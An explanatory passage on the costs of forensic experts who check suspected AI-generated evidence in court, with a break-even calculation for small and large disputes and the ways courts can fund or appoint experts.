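Forensic help costs from a few hundred dollars for hourly consulting to several thousand per project, and more in high-profile cases, according to NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025). Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) reports that there are too few analysts to check suspected fakes.

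Under draft Rule 901(c), the challenger must first pay to show that a recording may be fake, and the party offering it must then pay to prove that it is genuine. Requiring less evidence from the challenger would let a rich litigant burden a poor one with repeated challenges, while requiring more would leave a poor litigant unable to contest a convincing fake.

In a $10,000 dispute, a $4,000 expert is worth hiring only if the expert's evidence raises the chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points, assuming the winner can't recover the fee. In a $1 million dispute, an increase of more than 0.4 points is enough. Experts are therefore least likely to examine forged evidence in small claims and family cases, even though a parent could lose custody of a child.

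US federal courts can pay for an expert when a criminal defendant can't afford one. In civil cases, a federal judge can appoint a neutral expert and divide the fee between the parties. A judge can first order cheaper checks, starting with the original file, the phone that recorded it and the call records.
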